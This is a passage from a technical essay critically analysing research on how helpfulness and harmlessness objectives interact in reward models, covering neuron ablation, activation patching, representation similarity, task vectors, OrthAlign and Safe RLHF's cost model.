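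Averaged over the six backbones, the pooled models scored 50.3% on the helpfulness tests, a point below the helpfulness models' 51.3%. On the harmlessness tests they scored 60.6%, ten points below the harmlessness models' 70.8%. The larger loss on harmlessness is not surprising, since about three quarters of the pairs in HH-RLHF concern helpfulness. Model size matters here too, as pooling lowered SmolLM2-135M's harmlessness score by 18.6 points and SmolLM2-1.7B's by only 0.4.

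A large gain does not show up in these averages. XSTest, one of the sources for the harmlessness tests, contains dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

| Test | Helpfulness models | Harmlessness models | Pooled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
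| Refusals, offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, misleading answers from similar prompts | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The helpfulness models nearly always prefer the full answer, and the harmlessness models nearly always prefer the refusal. If the two halves of XSTest count equally, both kinds of model score just over 50%, about the same as guessing, while the pooled models score 75%. Only the pooled models learned to tell dangerous requests from alarming but innocent ones, because only they had training pairs of both kinds. The two-feature refusal model reached the same solution.

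The drop from 95.8% to 41.6% on dangerous requests is still serious, and leaves the pooled models slightly worse than chance. But a model that preferred every refusal would score 100% on that test, so the harmlessness models' 95.8% is a generous baseline.

Tanwar and Atanasova were surprised to find that the harmlessness models beat the helpfulness models on LLMBar's adversarial tests, in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. They suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. The results on AlpacaEval are a reason to doubt this. Its easy subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker chatbot, and the harmlessness models chose the GPT-4 Turbo answer only 17.8% of the time. A model that was harder to deceive should not prefer Alpaca's answers. It seems more likely that the harmlessness models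 prefer whichever answer the helpfulness models reject, which is the correct choice on tests designed to make the usual preference wrong.

The pooled models' scores were also closer to zero than the single-objective models' scores, even on pairs the pooled models ranked correctly. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that pooled models were under-confident.

### Behavioural retention

Accuracy doesn't record whether the pooled model gets the same items right as the single-objective models. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore defined a measure they call behavioural retention:

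retention = items that the pooled model and at least one single-objective model get right / items that at least one single-objective model gets right

Average retention was 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests, which they interpret as limited transfer from the single-objective models to the pooled one. Retention was high on easy instruction following and plain refusals, but low on LLMBar's adversarial tests, at around 0.25 on three of the four.

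However, retention adds little information beyond accuracy. The helpfulness and harmlessness models usually choose opposite answers, so at least one of them is right on most items, whatever the reason. The denominator of retention counts these items, so it covers nearly the whole test, and retention is close to the pooled model's accuracy. On dangerous requests, retention was 0.43 and accuracy was 41.6%. On XSTest's should-refuse items, they were 0.86 and 86.1%.

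The measure can also report a retention of 0.5 when no model has learned anything. If all three models guess at random between two answers, at least one single-objective model is right on 75% of the items, and the pooled model is right on half of those. A fairer version would count only the items that a single-objective model gets right under every random seed, which would remove many of the lucky guesses.

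### Choosing the neurons

A transformer, the usual design of language model, processes text in layers. Part of each layer consists of neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text. In SmolLM2, each neuron computes two numbers from the current representation h of the text, called its gate and its up value, and adds

gate × up × w

to that representation, where w is a list of numbers that training has fixed for that neuron. GPT-2 has a simpler design in which the neuron computes one activation and adds activation × w. At the end of the network, the reward model turns the final representation into a single score.

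Tanwar and Atanasova scored each neuron's importance by its average activation, using the helpfulness data for the helpfulness model and the harmlessness data for the harmlessness model. They called the top 10% of neurons in each model its objective-specific neurons. Most of these were in the last third of the layers, where earlier research has found more abstract features of text.

A neuron with a high average activation may not matter to the objective. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so if a neuron has an activation of 5 on both answers, its contribution cancels out unless later layers treat the answers differently. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 on refusals and 0 on full answers could determine which answer scores higher, but its average would be far too low to make the list.

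Most of the selected neurons may well be of the cancelling kind. Tanwar and Atanasova compared activations on the preferred and rejected answers and found that the typical difference across all neurons was between 0.001 and 0.005, depending on the model. They take this to mean that largely the same neurons process both answers. If so, a study of preferences should select the few neurons whose activations differ.

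Another problem is that, for SmolLM2, the paper defines activation as the output of the gate alone, so the importance score ignores the up value. A neuron whose gate averages 2 contributes almost nothing if its up value is 0.01 and a great deal if it is 3, but its score is the same in both cases.

They compared their rule with two others. One picked neurons at random, and the other picked those whose activations had changed most from the starting model, a method adapted from earlier work on safety neurons in chatbots. Switching off the neurons with the highest averages reduced accuracy most. This shows that those neurons are important to the network, but not that they are important to helpfulness or harmlessness in particular, because switching off any neuron the network needs for reading text would also reduce accuracy.

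### Switching neurons off

Tanwar and Atanasova ablated, or disabled, the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero, then reran the benchmarks to see what changed.

| Model and neurons ablated | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness model, its own top 10% | −12.9 points | +1.1 points |
| Helpfulness model, its own top 10% | +5.5 points | −7.0 points |

They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other. The results fit this conclusion, but they could also arise if disabling a tenth of a network's most active neurons simply breaks the reward model, so that it chooses at random. Its scores would then move toward chance. Each single-objective model starts well below chance on many of the other objective's tests, so breaking it would raise those scores and look like releasing a suppressed ability.

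The individual results favour this explanation. On each of RewardBench's 17 subtests, a model chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. Ablation moved 33 of the 34 results (17 for each of the two kinds of single-objective model) closer to 50%. The exception was a subtest on which the harmlessness models already scored 49.4%. Ablation raised the harmlessness models from 5.8% to 32.8% on XSTest's should-respond items and lowered them from 98.7% to 71.2% on its should-refuse items. It also moved the scores that the models gave to both preferred and rejected answers towards zero.

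Accuracy on HH-RLHF supports the same conclusion. After ablation, the helpfulness version of SmolLM2-1.7B fell from 74.5% to 50.4% on held-out helpfulness pairs, and the harmlessness version fell from 73.8% to 52.3% on harmlessness pairs. Both models lost nearly all ability to rank answers, so their behaviour on other tests provides little evidence about what the ablated neurons had been doing.

Setting activations to zero is also especially disruptive for neurons chosen for being highly active, because zero is far from their normal value. A common alternative replaces each activation with its average, which removes the information it carries but keeps its usual contribution. Tanwar and Atanasova tried this but rejected it because the results varied too much. With this method, the harmlessness version of GPT-2 Large averaged 79.4% on held-out pairs, above its intact 72.1%, while the harmlessness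 version of SmolLM2-360M averaged 22.1%. Zeroing gives more consistent results, but perhaps only because it consistently does a lot of damage.

Ablation had little effect on two of the six backbones. It changed harmlessness test scores by only 0.2 points for the harmlessness version of GPT-2 Large and by 1.5 points for that of GPT-2 Small. The paper attributes the GPT-2 Large result to a peculiarity of that model, not to a fault in the method. But two exceptions among six backbones weaken the claim that the selected neurons carry harmlessness in general.

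### Half the neurons overlap

Next, Tanwar and Atanasova compared the lists of selected neurons from different models. They define overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and pooled | 60% |
| Harmlessness and pooled | 50% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | about 50% |
| Random lists with the same number of neurons per layer | 30% |

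By that definition, if two lists each hold 10% of the neurons and overlap by 50%, two thirds of each list is shared, or 6.7% of the network. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the shared neurons make up under 5% of the network, which fits better if 50% means half of each list. This difference in size affects how to interpret an ablation discussed later.

The random baseline sensibly accounts for which layers the selected neurons are in. If those neurons were spread evenly over the layers, two random lists would overlap by only about 5%. The baseline's random lists overlap by 30% because the selected neurons are concentrated in a few late layers. A baseline that ignored the layers would have made the observed 50% overlap look far more impressive than it is.

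Still, 30% is too low a baseline, because it assumes the neurons have nothing in common except their layer. Both models started from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that was highly active before training probably stays highly active after it, whatever the objective. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report a case study in which finetuned language models reused functions their neurons had from pretraining. Two reward models with the same backbone should therefore overlap by well over 30% even if their objectives were unrelated.

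The natural baseline is the overlap between two models trained on the same objective with different seeds. Tanwar and Atanasova don't report it, although they had three seeds for every backbone and objective and could have computed it without further training. The published figures are compatible with a baseline of either 90% or 55%, for example. If it is 90%, a 50% overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness models means that the objectives select quite different neurons, but if it is 55%, the objective hardly affects which neurons are selected.

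One of their comparisons suggests that overlap may be a crude measure. The harmlessness model shares about as many neurons with the helpfulness model as with the pooled model, even though the helpfulness model ranks most answers the opposite way and the pooled model was trained on all of the same harmlessness pairs.

The lists also come from different text, since each model processed only its own half of HH-RLHF. A neuron that responds to words about violence could appear only on the harmlessness list because the helpfulness prompts seldom mention violence. Running both models on both halves would give four lists for each backbone instead of two and separate the effect of the training from that of the prompts.

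### Ablating the shared neurons

Two objectives can share neurons without interfering with each other, so Tanwar and Atanasova turned to the pooled models. They divided the selected neurons into those on both lists, those on only the harmlessness list and those on only the helpfulness list, and ablated each group in turn.

| Neurons ablated in the pooled model | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
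|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness list only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness list only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter most to the pooled model, but the comparison with the other groups is uneven. Neurons that make the top 10% in two models are likely to be the most active of all, so zeroing them disturbs the network more. If the overlap figure follows the paper's definition, the shared group is also twice as large as each of the others. A fair control would ablate random groups matched for size, layer and average activation. The results again look like general damage, because 16 of the 17 RewardBench subtest scores move towards 50%.

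Ablating the harmlessness-only neurons produced what may be the study's best evidence that some neurons serve one objective. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 5.9 points on all five subtests that reward only refusals, and rose by 6.2 and 9.7 points on the two that reward answering. The average change was small because these gains and losses nearly cancel, but both show that the pooled model became less inclined to prefer refusals. General damage can't explain this, because several of the scores moved *away* from 50%. On dangerous requests, for instance, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 37.7%. Ablating the helpfulness-only neurons mostly had the opposite effect, though the changes were no larger than two points.

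### Copying activations between models

The last experiment tests whether the shared neurons do the same thing in both single-objective models. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one network into another while both process the same text.

Tanwar and Atanasova patched the pooled model twice, once with activations from the helpfulness model and once with those from the harmlessness model. They scored each test +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The score should be positive if the shared neurons hold features that both objectives use in the same way, and negative if the neurons have incompatible roles under the two objectives.

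| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a baseline for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| On one list only | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, as a baseline for one list only | 0.000 | +0.019 |

On the harmlessness tests, the contrast between −0.500 and +0.375 is large. Eight tests and six backbones make 48 combinations, so if each gives one score, opposite results outnumber matching ones by 24. On the helpfulness tests, the surplus is only four out of 102 combinations, which is consistent with chance. The paper's general conclusion that shared neurons are areas of conflict therefore depends on the eight harmlessness tests, which are hardly independent because most of them measure the preference for refusals in slightly different ways.

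Even the strong result has a simpler explanation than conflict inside the pooled model. Patching may move the pooled model part of the way towards whichever model the activations came from. On XSTest's should-refuse items, the helpfulness models score 11.5%, the pooled models 86.1% and the harmlessness models 98.7%. Patching from the helpfulness models should then lower accuracy and patching from the harmlessness models should raise it, for a score of −1. The same should happen on any test where the pooled model's accuracy lies between the other two. That is true of all eight harmlessness tests but only seven of the 17 helpfulness tests, because on the rest the pooled model scores about the same as the helpfulness model or falls outside the range. The harmlessness score should therefore be clearly negative and the helpfulness score near zero, as observed.

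This explanation is consistent with part of the paper's claim. The prediction holds for the shared neurons and fails for the others, so the shared neurons seem to account for much of the difference in behavior between the two single-objective models. This doesn't show that they make the pooled model worse, because the pooled model could have learned activations that work well for both objectives. Patching in activations from the two single-objective models would still push it in opposite directions.

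Patching can also miss competition between the objectives. For example, a neuron that detects refusals might have the same activation in both single-objective models, but later layers use that activation to lower the score in the helpfulness model and raise it in the harmlessness model. The two objectives require opposite effects from this neuron, but copying its activation from one model to the other changes nothing because the difference is in the later weights applied to it.

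The agreement score records only the direction of each change, so a change of a tenth of a point counts as much as a change of twenty points. The results therefore don't show whether patching could undo the loss from pooling. An experiment could test this by copying the harmlessness model's activations into the shared neurons on red-team prompts only and measuring how much of the ten-point gap closes.

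The backbones that depended most on their most important neurons tended to lose less from pooling, whereas one might expect them to lose more if competition for those neurons caused interference. Zeroing the pooled model's own top 10% of neurons lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's score on the harmlessness tests by 27.6 points, the largest drop of any backbone, but pooling had lowered it by only 0.4. SmolLM2-135M lost 9.5 points from zeroing and 18.6 from pooling. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just six backbones and a more accurate model has more points to lose. The overlap for each backbone would make a better test, but the paper gives only the average.

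### Whether single neurons are the right thing to count

All of this assumes that a neuron is a sensible unit to study, which many researchers doubted until recently. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. If so, a neuron could appear on both lists for unrelated reasons, and counting it as shared would be misleading. Tanwar and Atanasova acknowledge that their shared neurons may have several meanings and leave the question to future work.

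The doubts have weakened in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are extra networks trained to split activations into cleaner parts. In October, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons have one main function. His evidence includes results from a model closely related to those in the 54-model study. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, where a 2023 attempt had made sense of only 1.7%.

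Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata also thinks that larger models have narrower neurons, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. If so, the small backbones used here would be harder to interpret than current models.

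*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bears more directly on how to choose the neurons. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it contributes to a language model's output as well as by what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't include the name.

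None of this work concerns reward models, but its approach would suit them because a reward model has only one output. A researcher could measure how much each neuron adds to the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A neuron that widens the gap between these scores on helpfulness pairs and narrows it on harmlessness pairs would help one objective and hurt the other, a conflict that average activation can't capture.

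## Comparing representations and weight changes

Any count of shared neurons, including one based on Tanwar and Atanasova's lists, depends on how researchers choose the neurons. Three other methods avoid this choice by comparing whole models trained from the same starting network. Researchers can compare the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next), test what information a simple classifier can extract from those states, or compare how training changed the weights.

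### Similarity of hidden states

Researchers give both models the same texts and record the hidden state at one position, usually the last word. This produces two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's average, they compute linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. Within each model, take the dot product of the states for every pair of texts, which is large when the two states are alike. CKA is the cosine between the two models' sets of dot products. A value of 1 means that the same texts are alike in both models, to the same relative degree.

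CKA ignores rotations and reflections, which is a problem for studying opposed objectives. Suppose each state in one model contains two numbers. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the topic, the second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the answer refuses, and all four combinations are equally common. If a second model has the same states but with the sign of the refusal number flipped, CKA between the two is still 1, even if both models add that number to their scores and so rank refusals in opposite ways. If the second model has no refusal number, CKA falls only to 0.99.

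*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.612 for pairs of trained models, but 0.864 for pairs with random weights. In another test, CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that two models make similar judgments.

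There appears to be no published CKA comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. The late layers may be the most useful ones to compare. In Usama and Chang's models, average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a classifier could detect whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Two copies of one starting model have a CKA of exactly 1 before training, so a value of 0.9 afterwards could be a large difference or a trivial one.

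### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's hidden state, while the model itself stays fixed. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six probing tests for reward models, using the hidden state from which the model computes its score. The harmlessness test uses answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the helpfulness test uses answers from HelpSteer. In the easier version of each test, the probe chooses between two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

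| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (no reward training) | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B (no reward training) | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | 74.0% | 63.8% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% |

RM-Gemma-2B's scores are what one would expect from probes that give the same answer to every text, so they may not show interference, even though they look like a clear case of helpfulness improving while harmlessness gets worse. A 3-billion-parameter reward model from a different family has exactly the same two scores. In the harder, three-class version, RM-Gemma-2B again gets 71.7% on helpfulness, and its harmlessness score is 45.5%, which is 100 minus 54.5. The class "helpful" covers the same answers in both versions, so a probe that always chose it would get the same score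 in both.

If so, always answering "helpful" gives 71.7% accuracy, and the probes for most of the reward models, including both Llama models in the table, do no better. But accuracy is a poor summary when the classes are this uneven, and these probes may still have learned something. Only 58% of the training answers were helpful, so a probe fitted to that share will choose "unhelpful" too often on the test.

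Huo and colleagues note that no model ranks high on all six qualities and suggest that current training may struggle to balance them. The Llama results show no sign of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, since both reward models improved on both tests. The tests also use different prompts, so a model could score low on one and high on the other because of the prompts rather than the criteria.

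A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 80.4% on harmlessness before any reward training, so a reward model trained from it on helpfulness alone would probably still encode harm, but harm wouldn't necessarily affect its score. Similarly, in the language models Usama and Chang tested on reasoning problems, removing the information that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers.

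*reward-lens* (2026) looks at use more directly by tracing score differences back to parts of the network. In Skywork, which outputs a single score, the ten most important parts were nearly the same for helpfulness, safety and other qualities, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00. In ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, the overlaps were 0.43 to 0.67. This suggests that training several outputs encourages some specialisation, though two models are too few to establish it.

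### Aligned weights and opposed scores

The third method subtracts the starting model's weights from the trained model's to get a task vector. Two task vectors can be compared by their cosine, as two gradients can. *DivMerge* (2025) reports that the cosine between vectors for different tasks is usually close to zero.

A positive cosine doesn't show that two reward models agree. Imagine that training changes only two weights. The first controls skills that both objectives need, such as recognising fluent text and following the format of a dialogue. The second raises the scores of refusals. Harmlessness training changes the weights by (3, 1) and helpfulness training by (3, −1). The cosine is

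(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

When a refusal and a full answer are equally fluent, the first weight adds the same amount to both scores, so only the second weight affects their ranking. That weight has opposite signs in the two models, so they rank every such pair in opposite orders. Their scores would be negatively correlated across these answers, as the scores of separately trained models can be (the subject of the next section). With a larger common component, as in (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine would be 0.98 and the scores would disagree just as much.

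Reward models can also disagree without a common component of this kind. A reward model computes its score by multiplying the last hidden state by a final set of weights. If these weights start with opposite signs in two models, training on opposite labels pushes the rest of each network toward the same changes.

There is some evidence that weight changes from training runs with different aims share large components. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions of weight changes after fine-tuning on useful data, on harmful data and for safety. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, which the paper attributes to a general "learning subspace" with no particular connection to safety.

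The common component has to be estimated from something other than the two vectors being compared, such as a third training run. Subtracting the average of the two vectors always leaves a cosine of −1, because it makes any two distinct vectors exactly opposite. In the example, it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1).

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the variance of each weight's change across models. The variance is 0 for the first weight in the example and 1 for the second, however large the shared change is. But it is also positive when only one objective changes a weight, so a positive variance doesn't show that the objectives change the weight in opposite directions.

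### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used swapped labels to remove part of the common component. They started from a chatbot that had learned to follow instructions and trained four copies of it with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One copy learned from the helpfulness labels and another from the same labels reversed. The other two did the same with the harmlessness labels. The preference vectors are

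helpfulness vector = weights after normal helpfulness labels − weights after reversed ones

harmlessness vector = weights after normal harmlessness labels − weights after reversed ones

The subtraction cancels any change that training makes regardless of the labels. Adding both vectors to the starting model gives a chatbot trained for both objectives, and a developer can scale either vector to strengthen or weaken its effect.

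| Starting model | Helpfulness vector and harmlessness vector | Changes from normal and reversed helpfulness labels | Helpfulness vectors from different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.382 | −0.652 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | −0.711 | 0.999 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.339 | −0.496 | 0.989 |

All the figures are cosines. The two objectives' vectors point in moderately similar directions. Random variation between runs can't explain why the cosines between them are so far below 1, because vectors for the same objective from different seeds are almost identical.

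The positive values are a little surprising, because both objectives used the same answers and the two labels disagree on slightly more than half of the pairs in the 10,000-pair release of this dataset. But swapping one criterion's labels for the other's can't remove a preference that both criteria share. If both favour clear, relevant answers, the pairs on which the labels agree may change the weights in a more consistent direction than the pairs on which they disagree.

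Liang and colleagues use the cosines to explain why they saw little trade-off, arguing that partly aligned objectives interfere less when combined. Adding both vectors to Llama-3.2-3B raised its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59, though a finer search over the vectors' strengths revealed mild trade-offs.

Research on merging models often draws the opposite conclusion from a positive cosine. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the cosine between task vectors ruined the merged model, even though each model still did its own task equally well. It also cites a finding that task vectors with a small overall cosine can still overlap heavily in the most important directions. The toy example shows how merging vectors with a high cosine could do damage. Adding (3, 1) and (3,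 −1) gives (6, 0), which doubles the shared change and erases the one that distinguished the objectives. The cosine alone is therefore not enough to determine whether combining two vectors is safe.

The scores are also weak evidence that the trade-off is small, because both can rise despite a serious loss of helpfulness. When Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the combined Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on both helpfulness (2.47, up from 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93, up from 3.25). But its average refusal rating on ordinary factual questions rose from 0.10 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is a complete refusal.

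The PPO runs also seem to contain a real case of a large common component. Across seeds, the weight changes from normal helpfulness training had a cosine of 0.925, and those from reversed training had a cosine of 0.874. The difference between them, which is the preference vector, had a cosine of only 0.257. If the noise is independent and equally large in each run, only about 2% of the reproducible change, measured by squared length, reversed with the labels, and almost all the rest was common to training a chatbot to be helpful and training it to be unhelpful.

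Liang and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of the vectors overlap. The overlap was 0.41 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it rose to 2.33 when they added vectors for honesty and psychological support. They interpret the rise as growing interference, but it mostly reflects the number of pairs. Four vectors form six pairs, so the average overlap is 0.39 per pair, about the same as for helpfulness and harmlessness alone.

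### Keeping the updates in separate subspaces

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to prevent interference by confining each new objective to directions that the earlier one barely used. They first train a chatbot for harmlessness. They then split each layer's weight change into separate directions with singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions by how strongly the change acts along them. During helpfulness training, they project every update onto a set of low-ranked directions:

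new update = ÛÛᵀ × helpfulness gradient

where the columns of Û are the permitted directions. To decide how many to permit, they artificially strengthen the low-ranked directions and check how far the chatbot's preference for safe answers weakens. By default, they keep at least two thirds of it.

The table compares OrthAlign with ordinary DPO. The harmless rate is how often a safety classifier accepts the model's replies to harmful requests, and the win rate measures helpfulness.

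| Chatbot and helpfulness data | DPO: harmless rate | DPO: win rate | OrthAlign: harmless rate | OrthAlign: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 66.5% | 72.3% | 88.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 71.2% | 59.2% | 93.8% | 65.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 51.0% | 74.2% | 80.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.1% | 69.1% | 90.3% | 63.1% |

The harmless rate rose by 22 to 45 points, while the win rate changed by no more than about 6 points. Much of the damage that ordinary helpfulness training does to safety is therefore avoidable.

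OrthAlign protects the first objective less well when helpfulness is trained before harmlessness. Training Llama-3 on UltraFeedback for helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 77.2%, and adding harmlessness training with OrthAlign lowered it to 61.9%. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to the order because the average of the two measures hardly changes, but the method was supposed to prevent this loss of helpfulness.

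Orthogonal weight changes can still interfere. In the toy example, harmlessness training has already changed the weights by (3, 1). Removing that direction from the helpfulness update (3, −1) leaves (0.6, −1.8), which is orthogonal to the first change but lowers the refusal weight by 1.8 instead of 1. The total is (3.6, −0.8), so the model now penalises refusals. Lin and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the gradient of the safety score lies within the protected directions. Their bound also limits increases in the safety score, but protection requires a limit on decreases.

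The gains may come mainly from restricting helpfulness training to a few directions, rather than from which directions are chosen. The harmlessness update occupies at most 16 directions in each layer. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random direction has on average only 0.4% of its squared length within those 16, so almost any small set of directions would be nearly orthogonal to them. The results fit this explanation: the harmless rate fell from 93.8% with 12 permitted directions to 81.3% with 26, while the win rate hardly changed from 14 upwards. Training in random subspaces of the same size would test it.

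### Baselines

Each of these measures needs three points of comparison before its value means much.

| Measure | Starting model | Two seeds of one objective | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | How far each objective moved the hidden states | The highest similarity to expect | Both tables must describe the same texts |
| Probes | What the network encoded before reward training | How much accuracy varies by chance | Otherwise one test may simply be easier |
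| Cosine between weight changes | The point from which to measure both changes | The highest cosine to expect, given noise | Otherwise the topics of the training data affect the cosine |

Comparing weight changes on the same prompts requires *training* on those prompts, so the data must be dual-labelled. Liang and colleagues' experiment meets all three conditions, but it measures chatbots. To repeat it with reward models, researchers would also have to give every copy the same initial scoring weights, because different initial weights could reverse the sign of the cosine without changing how the models rank answers.

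## Separately trained reward and cost models

Training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness rules out interference between them, but not leakage. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The prompt's topic affects the cost model's loss in a way that it doesn't affect an ordinary pairwise loss.

### The two losses

Both models start from LLaMA-7B, an open language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Each prompt has three to six answers, which annotators compare in pairs. The reward model uses the usual pairwise loss on the helpfulness labels:

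reward loss = −log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

The cost model trains on the same pairs but uses the harmlessness labels, along with each answer's own safety label. Write s = +1 for an unsafe answer and s = −1 for a safe one. Then

cost loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

where s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two answers. The pairwise term puts the answers in order. The two classification terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. To see what they add, take an unsafe answer and a safe one, and raise both costs by 10.

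| Cost of unsafe answer | Cost of safe answer | Pairwise term | Unsafe label | Safe label | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 9.05 |

The pairwise term is the same in both rows, so it can't determine the zero point on its own. The classification terms become much larger after the shift because the safe answer now has a positive cost.

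Dai and colleagues explain these terms by imagining an answer with a cost of 0, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Labelling an answer unsafe is like judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and σ(C) is the Bradley–Terry probability of that judgement. The whole loss therefore still consists of comparisons, but these terms compare every answer to every prompt with the same fixed point.

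### How the topic of a prompt can raise the cost

That shared fixed point allows the prompt's topic to affect the cost. The cost can be written as C = t + u, where t depends only on the prompt and u also depends on the answer. t cancels in the pairwise term, which contains a difference of costs, but remains in the classification terms, which contain the cost itself.

Suppose that annotators call 80% of the answers to questions about weapons unsafe, but only 20% of the answers to questions about disputes at work. A model that ignored the answers and used only t would minimise the classification loss with

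t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 for weapons, and t = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39 for disputes

A cost model that used only the question would classify 80% of the answers correctly, and it would give every refusal to a weapons question a positive cost. A trained cost model also uses the answer, which corrects most of these errors. But an answer with u = −1 would still get a cost of 0.39 on the weapons question and −2.39 on the dispute, so the model would classify it as unsafe in the first case and safe in the second.

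Some dependence on the prompt is legitimate, since "Yes, that would work" is harmless as a reply about a recipe and dangerous as a reply about a bomb. The topic causes leakage when it changes the score even though the answer's content already settles whether the answer is safe.

During reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF trains the chatbot on reward − λ × cost, up to a scaling factor. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a limit and falls while it is below. The limit was 0 in the first of the three training rounds and −3 in the other two. If a prompt's topic adds 1 to the cost of every answer, the same answer still scores best at a fixed λ. But the topic also raises the average cost, which raises λ and makes the chatbot more cautious on all prompts. A larger share of weapons questions could therefore make it more reluctant to answer questions on other topics.

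Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the squared scores of both models in the second and third rounds, but not in the first. For the reward model, this penalty favours scores centred on zero for each prompt, which limits arbitrary differences between prompts.

### Accuracy and the scatter plots

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
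| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The last column describes a separate pair of models, trained on balanced data from all three rounds.

Both models' ranking accuracies are within about five percentage points of the estimated limit set by disagreement among raters. Raters agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons. If the raters' mistakes are independent, even a perfect model could match only about 81% of one rater's labels, and the reward model matched 78%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 79% for the harmlessness rankings, compared with the cost model's 74%.

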